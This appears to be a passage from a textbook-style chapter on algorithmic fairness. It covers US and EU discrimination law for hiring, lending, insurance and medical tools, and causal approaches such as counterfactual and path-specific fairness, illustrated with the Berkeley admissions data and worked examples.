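*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, which is a sensitive attribute named in a statute. Accurate statistics about a group are no defense. Los Angeles once made female employees of its water and power department pay about 15 percent more into their pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled this illegal, since many women do not outlive the average man.

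*Disparate impact* means using a rule that is the same for everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. An employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate.

These two ideas place conflicting demands on model builders. Suppose 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants pass a hiring test. If the employer keeps the test, rejected Black applicants may sue over its impact. Lowering the pass mark for Black applicants alone is disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. That rules out the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues recommend for hiring a chosen share of each group.

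Even discarding a test can be illegal. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion, because the city had acted on the basis of race without strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

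### Business necessity

The Duke Power Company once openly confined Black employees at a North Carolina plant to its lowest-paid department. In July 1965, on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, it began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, of new employees in any other department. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well.

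In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate. "The touchstone is business necessity," the Court wrote. If a requirement excludes more Black applicants, the employer has to show that it is related to job performance, and Duke Power had no such evidence. Congress added this rule, known as disparate impact, to the employment statute, Title VII, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

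Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes how such a case has usually proceeded:

1. The worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The last step is especially important for predictive models. Höltgen and Oliver found that models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different gaps between groups, so a worker may be able to point to a similarly accurate model with a smaller gap.

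In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts, proposed a much weaker test. According to Knappenberger, the test would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. Duke Power's belief that diplomas would improve its workforce might have met that requirement. The company's history of segregation could still have counted against it, because the opinion would keep liability for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

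### Collecting, auditing, training and deciding

The law treats a company's use of a protected attribute differently depending on the stage at which the company uses it. The most detailed rules are for lending. They come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Act.

**Collecting.** Lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* lists exceptions, including self-tests and monitoring required by a court or an enforcement agency. But large employers must report their workers' race and sex. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that employers' duties do not change until the agency issues a final rule.

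**Auditing.** A lender may use race and sex in a self-test of its own compliance. Lenders without this data often estimate race from surnames and addresses, then compare approval rates. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep doing this, but it declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), partly because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. An audit does not change anyone's score, so it is hard to call the audit itself discrimination. But a lender that finds a disparity then has to decide what to do about it.

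The law is least settled on using sensitive attributes in training. Yang and Dobbie describe a legal consensus that it is probably unconstitutional for a government to use race as an input. They argue that fitting a model with race and then averaging it out is different, because the finished model gives the same prediction whatever a person's race. For private lenders, CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* also forbids taking race into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants." That wording is broad enough to cover training, even if the finished model does not use race.

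Regulation B bars race and sex as inputs to a lending decision, however well they predict repayment. It also bars lenders from using statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but applicants aged 62 or older have to receive at least as many points as the most favored younger group. Suppose the data justify 10 points for people in their twenties, 30 for people in their forties and 20 for people 62 or older. The lender may give people in their twenties only 10 points but has to give the oldest group at least 30.

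Lenders may use separate scorecards by age, much like the decoupled classifiers described earlier. For example, one card can cover applicants in their twenties and another everyone older. The regulation does not treat this as scoring age, because the card that covers elderly applicants also covers a wide range of other ages.

### Are race-aware design steps discrimination?

Many repairs computer scientists propose require a designer to know people's race. Some legal scholars defend such repairs as a form of affirmative action, which the law permits only under strict conditions. The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this defense concedes too much, because courts should ask whether a repair is discrimination at all before asking whether it is justified.

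Kim points out that the law allows some awareness of race. Employers collect demographic data, and courts have allowed them to try to recruit a more diverse pool of applicants. A model's designer also chooses the data, the outcome to predict and the method, and none of these choices is inevitable. Several models may predict equally well, so no single correct one exists before the designer considers race. A person whom the final model rejects therefore cannot necessarily claim to have lost something they were entitled to.

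Kim gives the example of a tool that directed more health care resources to white patients than to Black patients with the same needs. The tool predicted what patients would cost, and Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients. A designer who discovers this by comparing the tool's results by race can make it predict illness instead. The new tool applies the same rule to everyone and measures need better. Kim considers it lawful to redefine the problem or repair poor data, but thinks some other strategies are probably illegal and the legality of several uses of race when making predictions is unclear.

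The strongest evidence against this view is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), decided after Kim wrote, in which the Supreme Court ended the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court described equal protection as "universal in its application", so a government that uses race needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. In explaining a new rule on federal funding, the Department of Justice (2025) infers that the problem begins before the admissions decision. It argues that an organization that fears liability for unequal outcomes has to study outcomes by race and may then change its policies to alter those outcomes, which the Department considers racial balancing.

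Critics of this argument told the CFPB that the Harvard case concerned admissions and did not address disparate impact. Harvard considered the race of individual applicants competing for a fixed number of places. A lender that finds a better measure of income can approve more people without rejecting anyone else. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that let a Virginia high school adopt race-neutral admissions criteria, even though the school board had wanted a more diverse student body. Declining to review a case sets no precedent, but it left the ruling in place.

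Kim's point about entitlement is weaker. A Black applicant rejected because of race can sue without being entitled to the job, so a white applicant could argue that the same principle applies when a designer picks a model because of its results by race. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Ames* holds disparate-treatment plaintiffs to the same standard of evidence whatever their group.

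Correcting a faulty label therefore looks much safer than choosing among equally accurate models solely to narrow a racial gap, because the designer can defend the correction on accuracy alone. Timing also matters, since New Haven discarded its exam results after candidates had studied for and taken the exam, whereas a developer who revises a model before using it has not yet given anyone a result to rely on.

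### What American agencies have changed

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on it.

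An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so its effect depends on who else can enforce the law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Since 2001, only the government has been able to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under it. When the Justice Department removed its own regulations in December 2025, nobody could enforce them any longer against the programs it funds. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the removal conflicts with the department's July 2025 advice that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

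The Department of Transportation has made a similar change to its Title VI rules. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

Employment is different, because workers can still sue under the provision that Congress passed in 1991. The EEOC is instead withdrawing guidance. In June 2026 it rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, though J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions permitting some of these plans still stand. The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines that explain how employers can show a test is related to the job. The law firm Ogletree reports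 a projected date of November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal as under White House review. Without the guidelines, employers would face the same lawsuits with less advice on how to defend themselves.

Lending law has changed the most. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. An April 2026 CFPB rule removed that test. Regulation B now covers a neutral feature only if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and someone designed or applied it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of that attribute.

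This matters for machine learning because a model can learn to use proxies that nobody intended. Under the new rule, a lender may have no liability if ordinary training gives a large weight to a feature that stands in for race, but it may have more if it deliberately favors such a feature to help a disadvantaged group. The simulated employer that equalized hiring by favoring long hair used a proxy in this deliberate way, so a lender that copied the method would take a serious legal risk.

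The CFPB bases its rule on the wording of the credit law, which lacks the phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", found in the employment and housing laws. Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to the credit law. They can also cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognized disparate impact under a housing provision on real-estate lending that has no such phrase of its own. The CFPB answers that closely related housing provisions do refer to effects, while nothing in the credit law does. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact in credit, and two more have assumed it without deciding, but none analyzed the wording closely.

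The plaintiffs in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) ask a federal court to set the rule aside. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that it took effect on July 21, 2026. Both sides have until January 2027 to finish their written arguments. Mortgage lenders remain subject to disparate-impact claims under the housing law, and some state laws also allow such claims.

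### Medical decision tools

Hospitals have more freedom than lenders to use race or sex. A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids them from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models and paper flowcharts. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination.

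The rule does not ban such inputs. A hospital can keep sex in a heart-risk score if it has good medical reasons, but it should know that the score uses sex and consider whether using it harms anyone. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) writes that federal requirements are narrowing and offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. Hospitals that adopt such criteria would have a record of their reasons even if federal officials stopped asking for one.

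### The European Union

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is illegal as indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American agencies are abandoning this kind of liability, while in Europe the main difficulty is getting the data to detect such discrimination.

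European Union law bars insurers from using sex to set individual premiums, even where it accurately predicts risk. A 2004 directive banned this practice but let governments exempt insurers where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged Belgium's exemption for life insurance. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the provision that allowed such exemptions, with effect from December 21, 2012.

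In *Test-Achats*, the Court reasoned that the directive's goal was equal premiums for men and women, and that an exemption with no end date could postpone that goal forever. The ruling did not depend on a finding that sex fails to predict claims. In the United States, the *Manhart* decision reached a similar result for pensions, but it applies only to employers. States regulate other insurance, and many still allow prices to differ by sex.

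The European ban does not cover age, so an insurer can still charge a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old. European Commission guidelines also allow features that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. Prices set without using sex can therefore still differ between men and women on average, which may help explain the widening gap that Ben-Porat and colleagues describe.

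Data-protection law restricts collecting sensitive attributes and using them to audit models. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a European bank can check its model for differences between men and women more easily than for differences between ethnic groups.

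An exception in the AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, process these special kinds of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not permit a company to use ethnicity as an ordinary input to its decisions.

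In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this exception in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The proposal replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems. It also extended the permission to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing was necessary and proportionate. Under the Commission's text, a bank that bought a credit model could use data on ethnicity to test the model on its own customers, instead of relying on the developer's tests. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

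## Which routes from the attribute to the outcome are fair?

An employer may use a strength test that more men than women pass if the job requires that strength, but may not mark women down for being women. Sex affects who gets hired in both cases, but the law treats them differently because of how that effect arises. In 2017 and 2018, several groups of computer scientists proposed applying the same idea to predictive models by mapping the routes through which a sensitive attribute influences a decision, judging which are fair, and removing only the influence through the unfair ones.

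### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example,

sex → department → admission

represents a university where sex influences admission only by influencing where people apply. Department is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. An extra arrow straight from sex to admission would mean that departments treat men and women differently once they have applied. A route is any chain of arrows that leads forward from the attribute to the decision.

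Two variables can also be correlated because they share a cause, called a *confounder*. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lawn sprinkler and rain, which both depend on the time of year. If the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season, a running sprinkler is a sign that rain is unlikely, but switching it on does not prevent rain. The first fact concerns P(rain ∣ sprinkler on) and the second concerns P(rain ∣ do(sprinkler on)), where *do* marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and removes every arrow that points into it. Ordinary training estimates only probabilities of the first kind.

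A full causal model also has an equation for each variable, which calculates its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else about the person. With these equations, researchers can ask a *counterfactual* question, such as how a particular woman would have fared if she had been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give three steps:

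1. Infer the woman's noise terms from her records.
2. Change her sex in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on sex, and keep her noise terms the same.

### Why Berkeley rejected more women

In the fall of 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the gap and found no pattern of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025).

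Two of the largest departments show how this can happen:

| | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| Department F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Both together | 1,198 | 45% | 449 | 25% |

Women did better than men in each department but much worse in the two combined, because three quarters of the women applied to department F. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

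Many researchers consider the route through department choice fair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, say that this effect of gender "is not unfair." Applicants decide where to apply, and a committee can judge only its own department's applicants. Others reply that the choice may be a response to unfair treatment. Perhaps the departments that admitted most of their applicants were unwelcoming to women, or had a reputation for treating them badly. The university also decides how many places each department has. Someone judging the admissions committees may therefore accept a route that someone judging the whole university would reject.

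Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that even the comparison within departments could mislead. Suppose a department admits 90 percent of well-prepared men and 40 percent of other men, but only 70 percent of well-prepared women and 20 percent of other women. Every woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally prepared man. If 50 percent of the men who apply and 90 percent of the women are well prepared, the department still admits 65 percent of each group. Preparation is a confounder because it affects both where people apply and whether they get in, and the Berkeley data do not include it.

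Bhadane and colleagues give a formula for the range of direct effects that fit the records if such a confounder may exist. In the data on the six largest departments, being a woman could have lowered or raised the chance of admission to department A by as much as roughly 80 percentage points. If the range for any department had excluded zero, that would have been evidence of discrimination. None did in a million simulated draws based on the data, so they call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these records.

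### Banning every route, or only some

Kusner and colleagues propose the strictest rule. A prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for a person with features x in group a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. U stands for the person's noise terms, and A←a′ means that the model recalculates everything as if the person had belonged to group a′. A prediction that uses only variables the attribute does not affect always meets this rule.

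In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let a driver's preference for red be X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else. Accident risk is U. If U has a variance of 1, the best linear model that doesn't see race gives X a weight of 0.8, so it charges equally aggressive drivers in the two groups different amounts. Giving the model race makes it fair in this example, because it can then calculate X − A, which is exactly U.

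The rule is too strict for many purposes, because it treats all of an attribute's effects as unfair. Bhadane and colleagues show that in the Berkeley case it implies demographic parity, so the university would have to offset the effect of department choice. It would also stop the doctor in the earlier example from using workplace exposure if belonging to group b leads people into hazardous jobs. Kusner and colleagues defend the rule with a loan example. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, more people in that group will default, and a lender that relies on the likelihood of default penalizes them for something outside their control. This is a good argument about loans, but it doesn't justify stopping a doctor from using exposure to help a patient.

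*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines a *resolving variable* as one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as fair, such as department choice on the first view of Berkeley. It closely resembles a critical feature, the subject of the next section. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some route from the attribute to the decision passes through no resolving variable. This definition reflects what the paper calls the skeptic's view, on which every route is suspect until someone justifies it. On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that people have marked as a proxy, such as a name.

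Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the pattern of the data can always detect unresolved discrimination. They construct two processes that produce identical data and identical best predictions. In one, the attribute influences the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other some of its influence bypasses that variable. Statistical criteria such as equalized odds therefore cannot show which routes the attribute's influence takes.

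They also show why removing only the unfair part usually requires the attribute. Suppose a feature depends on sex and on a resolving variable E:

X = αA + βE + noise.

A model that receives A can subtract αA from X and keep the rest. A blind model has no general way to separate αA from the rest of X, and in this example it has to discard X.

*Path-specific fairness* allows people to judge whole routes instead of variables. A decision is fair in this sense if changing the person's attribute along only the unfair routes would not have changed it. The method leaves institutions to decide which routes are fair, as *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes, so two universities could apply it correctly to the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

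### Removing three unfair points and leaving one

Chiappa and Gillam explain their method with a linear model, which an invented company can make concrete. The company predicts employees' performance ratings, Y, in order to choose whom to promote. A is 1 for women and 0 for men, M is the number of major projects an employee has led, and L is the number of professional certificates the employee has earned. Suppose the equations are

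M = 6 − 2A + noise

L = 1 − A + 0.5M + noise

Y = 3 − A + 0.5M + L + noise.

Managers give women two fewer projects to lead, and raters mark women down by a point for the same record. The company considers both unfair. Leading projects also helps people earn certificates. Apart from this effect, women choose to take one fewer certificate on average, which the company considers fair.

In a linear model, the effect along a route is the product of the weights on its arrows:

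| Route | Effect on the rating | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −1 | Unfair |
| A → M → Y | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | Unfair |
| A → M → L → Y | −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1 | Unfair |
| A → L → Y | −1 × 1 = −1 | Fair |

The third route passes through certificates, but it is unfair because it begins with the unfair allocation of projects. Write θ(a→y) for the weight on the arrow from A to Y, and so on. The total unfair effect is then

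θ(a→y) + θ(a→m)θ(m→y) + θ(a→m)θ(m→l)θ(l→y)

= θ(a→y) + θ(a→m)[θ(m→y) + θ(l→y)θ(m→l)]

= −1 − 2 × (0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = −3.

To remove it, the company adds 3 to every woman's predicted rating. This raises the average prediction for women from 6 to 9, while the average for men stays at 10. The remaining gap of 1 comes from the route the company considers fair.

An earlier method, by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, also removes the unfair effect, but it averages over M and L when it makes a prediction. They justify the averaging by the limits their method may place on the model's weights. Chiappa and Gillam reply that their method would need it even without those limits, because a woman's recorded projects and certificates already contain the effect of unfair treatment. But averaging also discards what those records reveal about the individual:

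| | Projects | Certificates | Original prediction | With 3 added back | With M and L averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Beth | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Ana has led three more projects than the average woman, and Beth two fewer. Adding 3 preserves the difference between them, while averaging gives every woman the same prediction.

The three counterfactual steps give the same result. Ana's noise term for projects is 3, since the average woman leads 4 and she has led 7. Without the unfair allocation, she would have led 9. Her noise term for certificates is 1.5, so with 9 projects she would have earned 6 certificates. That number still reflects women's choice to take one fewer certificate. Without the raters' penalty, the equation for Y then gives 3 + 4.5 + 6 = 13.5.

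One of the three points added to Ana's prediction undoes the raters' bias, so it should bring the prediction closer to the quality of her work. If leading projects makes people better at their jobs, the other two points do not make the prediction more accurate, because they credit her with experience that she should have had but did not get. A company might reasonably give this credit when it chooses people to train for senior jobs. But a hospital that predicts who needs surgery has to know how ill patients are, not how ill they would have been in a fairer society.

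The correction also requires the company to use each employee's sex. Adding 3 points to women's scores has the same effect as lowering their cutoff by 3, so in the United States it would raise the same legal difficulties as separate cutoffs.

### When the relationships are not linear

Real data rarely follow such simple equations. If the effect of sex on M depends on age and the model omits this, the error ends up in the noise terms. Those terms then differ between men and women, and a correction that keeps them also keeps some of the unfair effect.

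Chiappa and Gillam therefore use neural networks, in a method related to those for separating factors that a later section covers:

1. Give each variable that needs correction a hidden variable, H, to hold what is particular to the person.
2. Train networks to infer H from a person's records, and to reconstruct those records and predict the outcome from H, the attribute and the other causes.
3. Penalize the model during training if the values of H for men and women have different distributions.
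4. For a new person, draw many plausible values of H. For each one, recalculate M as if the person had the baseline value of the attribute, such as male.
5. Recalculate L from the corrected M and the person's actual attribute. Then predict Y with the attribute at its baseline along the direct route, and average the predictions.

The first test used the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, altered so that departments favored men. A model that used sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6 percent accuracy. A model that used only department reached 67.9 percent. This was the target because a fair model should not reproduce the added discrimination. The new method reached 67.1 percent, so it removed the direct route from sex to the decision and kept most of the information about departments.

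The second test used American census data on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Chiappa and Gillam treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair, and left other routes alone, such as the one through education. They began to penalize differences in H after 5,000 training steps.

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
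|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

Nabi and Shpitser's method had reached 72 percent accuracy on these data. The new method did better, but a model can get about 74 percent by giving everyone the same answer. After 8,000 to 15,000 steps, the correction had removed roughly a third of the model's accuracy above that baseline. Some of this loss is intended, because the recorded incomes include the effects the method is meant to remove. The drop at 20,000 steps is more concerning, because the penalty seems to have erased useful information too.

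In the third test, on 1,000 German loan applicants, they treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, checking accounts and housing as unfair. Accuracy was about 76 percent with or without the correction, but the test set had only 300 people, so small differences in accuracy could have been missed.

All three experiments take the causal diagram as given. They show that the method can remove the effect along a chosen route, but not that the diagrams for income and credit are correct.

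### Routes that lead only to the label

The raters' penalty in the promotion example lowers the recorded rating without changing the quality of anyone's work. In general, label bias is a route from the attribute to the recorded label that bypasses the true outcome.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known case, the health care tool described earlier that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. The designers wanted the route from need to cost. But race also affects cost through access to care, and that route does not pass through need.

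Suppose that each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending on a white patient and $700 on a Black patient, and that a program accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. A white patient qualifies with more than 8 units of need, but a Black patient must have more than 11.4. A perfectly accurate aware model of cost would produce this result. A designer could scale up the predictions for Black patients, but predicting a direct measure of illness would be simpler and would remove the unfair route for everyone.

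Crime is harder, because nobody has a complete record of who commits it. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrests. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so someone without an arrest may not have been caught. They suggest estimating the differences in enforcement as hidden variables and using them to make predictions. This can work only if the model of enforcement is right.

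Label bias can also make a useful feature harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, argue against giving a model every feature that improves its predictions. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Their example is geography in a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime.

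To see how this can happen, let B be a person's tendency to commit crimes and Z the intensity of policing in their neighborhood. The two are unrelated. The person's criminal record is R = B + Z + noise, and their future arrests are B + Z. If B, Z and the noise are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best predictions are

future arrests: 0.5R + 0.5Z

actual crime: 0.5R − 0.5Z.

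Suppose two defendants each have a record of R = 3, but one is from a heavily policed neighborhood (Z = 1) and the other is from a lightly policed one (Z = −1). The expected number of arrests is 2 for the first defendant and 1 for the second. But the same record is weaker evidence of crime where police make more arrests, so the expected level of crime is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. A model trained on arrests will therefore rank the two in the wrong order for crime if it receives the neighborhood, and will score them equally if it does not.

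Across the whole population, adding the neighborhood to the model raises the score's correlation with future arrests from 0.82 to 0.87 but lowers its correlation with actual crime from 0.58 to 0.41. A developer who checked the model only against arrest records would conclude that the neighborhood had improved it.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing the direction of a correlation with an outcome that nobody has recorded. Developers have to argue for that direction from a causal diagram or measure the true outcome more carefully for a sample of people.

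### What if the data cannot identify the routes?

The most practical objection is that calculating the effect along a route requires knowing the causal diagram and measuring the important confounders. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that complete diagrams are rarely available.

Mistakes can be hard to notice. Suppose that in the promotion example an unrecorded trait, diligence, leads people to earn more certificates and also improves their ratings, by one point for each extra certificate. The fitted equation for ratings is then Y = 2 + 2L. It gives certificates twice their true weight and gives sex and projects no weight at all, so the raters' bias seems to have disappeared. The estimated unfair effect is

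0 − 2 × (0 + 2 × 0.5) = −2.

The company would add back 2 points instead of 3. The equation would still be the best linear prediction of ratings from these data, and its accuracy would not reveal the error.

*Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to deal with hidden variables. Researchers can look for special conditions, such as a small randomized experiment, that let them estimate an effect without the missing variable. Or they can infer the missing variable from the recorded ones, as the neural method does with H. But the recorded variables may not contain enough information to determine it, and the estimates can then remain biased.

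A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of effects that fit the data, as Bhadane and colleagues did. Their paper, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), proposes a general algorithm for this. If the unfair effect on women's ratings were between −5 and −1, the company would know that it should add back at least 1 point. It would learn nothing from a range like the one for Berkeley's department A.

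Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on a valid diagram, but argue that drawing one encourages people to examine the data and state their assumptions. Statistical criteria lack this advantage and do not reveal the routes either, so there is good reason to use diagrams when discussing a decision. But a company needs much stronger evidence that its diagram is right before using it to change individual scores by a precise amount.

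### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to the results of these rules even when the diagram is known. They consider a college that values each applicant by

u = (chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group),

where λ is zero or more and measures how much someone values diversity. They prove that for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*. In other words, the college could adopt another policy that everyone with such preferences would like better, whatever their λ.

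In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. Its fairness rule allows race to influence admission through preparation, but not through the separate effect of opportunities on scores, which might reflect access to test coaching. The best policy that satisfies this rule is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

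Suppose the applicants most likely to be admitted under some policy have a 40 percent chance. The rule requires that their chance would still average 40 percent if their race had been different along the unfair route. In that case they might have had any of the possible scores. No score gives a chance above 40 percent, so the average can be 40 percent only if every score gives exactly 40 percent. The same argument then applies to the other group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

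A college can easily improve on a lottery in both graduation and diversity. Suppose 50 applicants from each of two groups apply for 20 places, and half of all applicants would graduate. A lottery would admit about 10 from each group, and about 10 of those admitted would graduate. If the college instead admits the 11 strongest applicants from the underrepresented group and the 9 strongest from the other, and 80 percent of them graduate, it has 16 graduates and a more diverse class.

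The lottery result doesn't apply if the unfair route lowers every affected applicant's score by the same amount. The college can then satisfy the rule by using separate cutoffs that differ by that amount. The promotion example works because unfair treatment lowers every woman's score by exactly 3 points. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. Some versions of path-specific fairness also avoid the lottery by comparing broader groups of applicants instead of people with identical records, but everyone with the stated preferences would usually still prefer another policy.

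Defenders of causal fairness can reply that these preferences concern only who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to base admissions on a biased test might accept fewer graduates. But they would also have to accept a less diverse class than the college could otherwise have, which is hard to justify if the goal is to help the people the test disadvantages.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead choose policies by their expected consequences and state any preference for diversity openly. This also requires causal knowledge of how admission affects each student. The policies they favor use a separate cutoff for each group, which American colleges can hardly adopt for race after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Harvard's admissions.

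### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject the diagrams themselves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An arrow from sex to department choice treats sex as one thing and the choice as another, which sex causes.
2. Sex and race, in the sense that matters for discrimination, are social categories. They consist partly of expectations and practices, including which subjects people expect women to study.
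3. Nobody can therefore change a person's sex in a model, hold those practices fixed and still be studying the effect of sex in that sense.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) similarly criticizes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory behind causal diagrams. Pearl says the central issue in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The criticism is that this reduces race to something like skin color.

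One reply is to study what decision-makers perceive. Nilforoshan and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers change only the name on a job application. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend studying proxies such as names, because intervening on a name is much easier to define than intervening on race. An employer who responds differently to applications that differ only in the name is discriminating, whatever race or sex is.

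This works well for the direct route. In the promotion example, the company could give raters identical records with men's and women's names and see whether the one-point penalty appears. It could test project allocation similarly, by asking managers to assign work to employees whose files differ only in the name. The route through certificates is harder to test because it begins with women's own choices, and changing the name on a file can't show which certificates Ana would have taken if she had grown up as a man.

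## Can the legitimate part of a disparity be measured?

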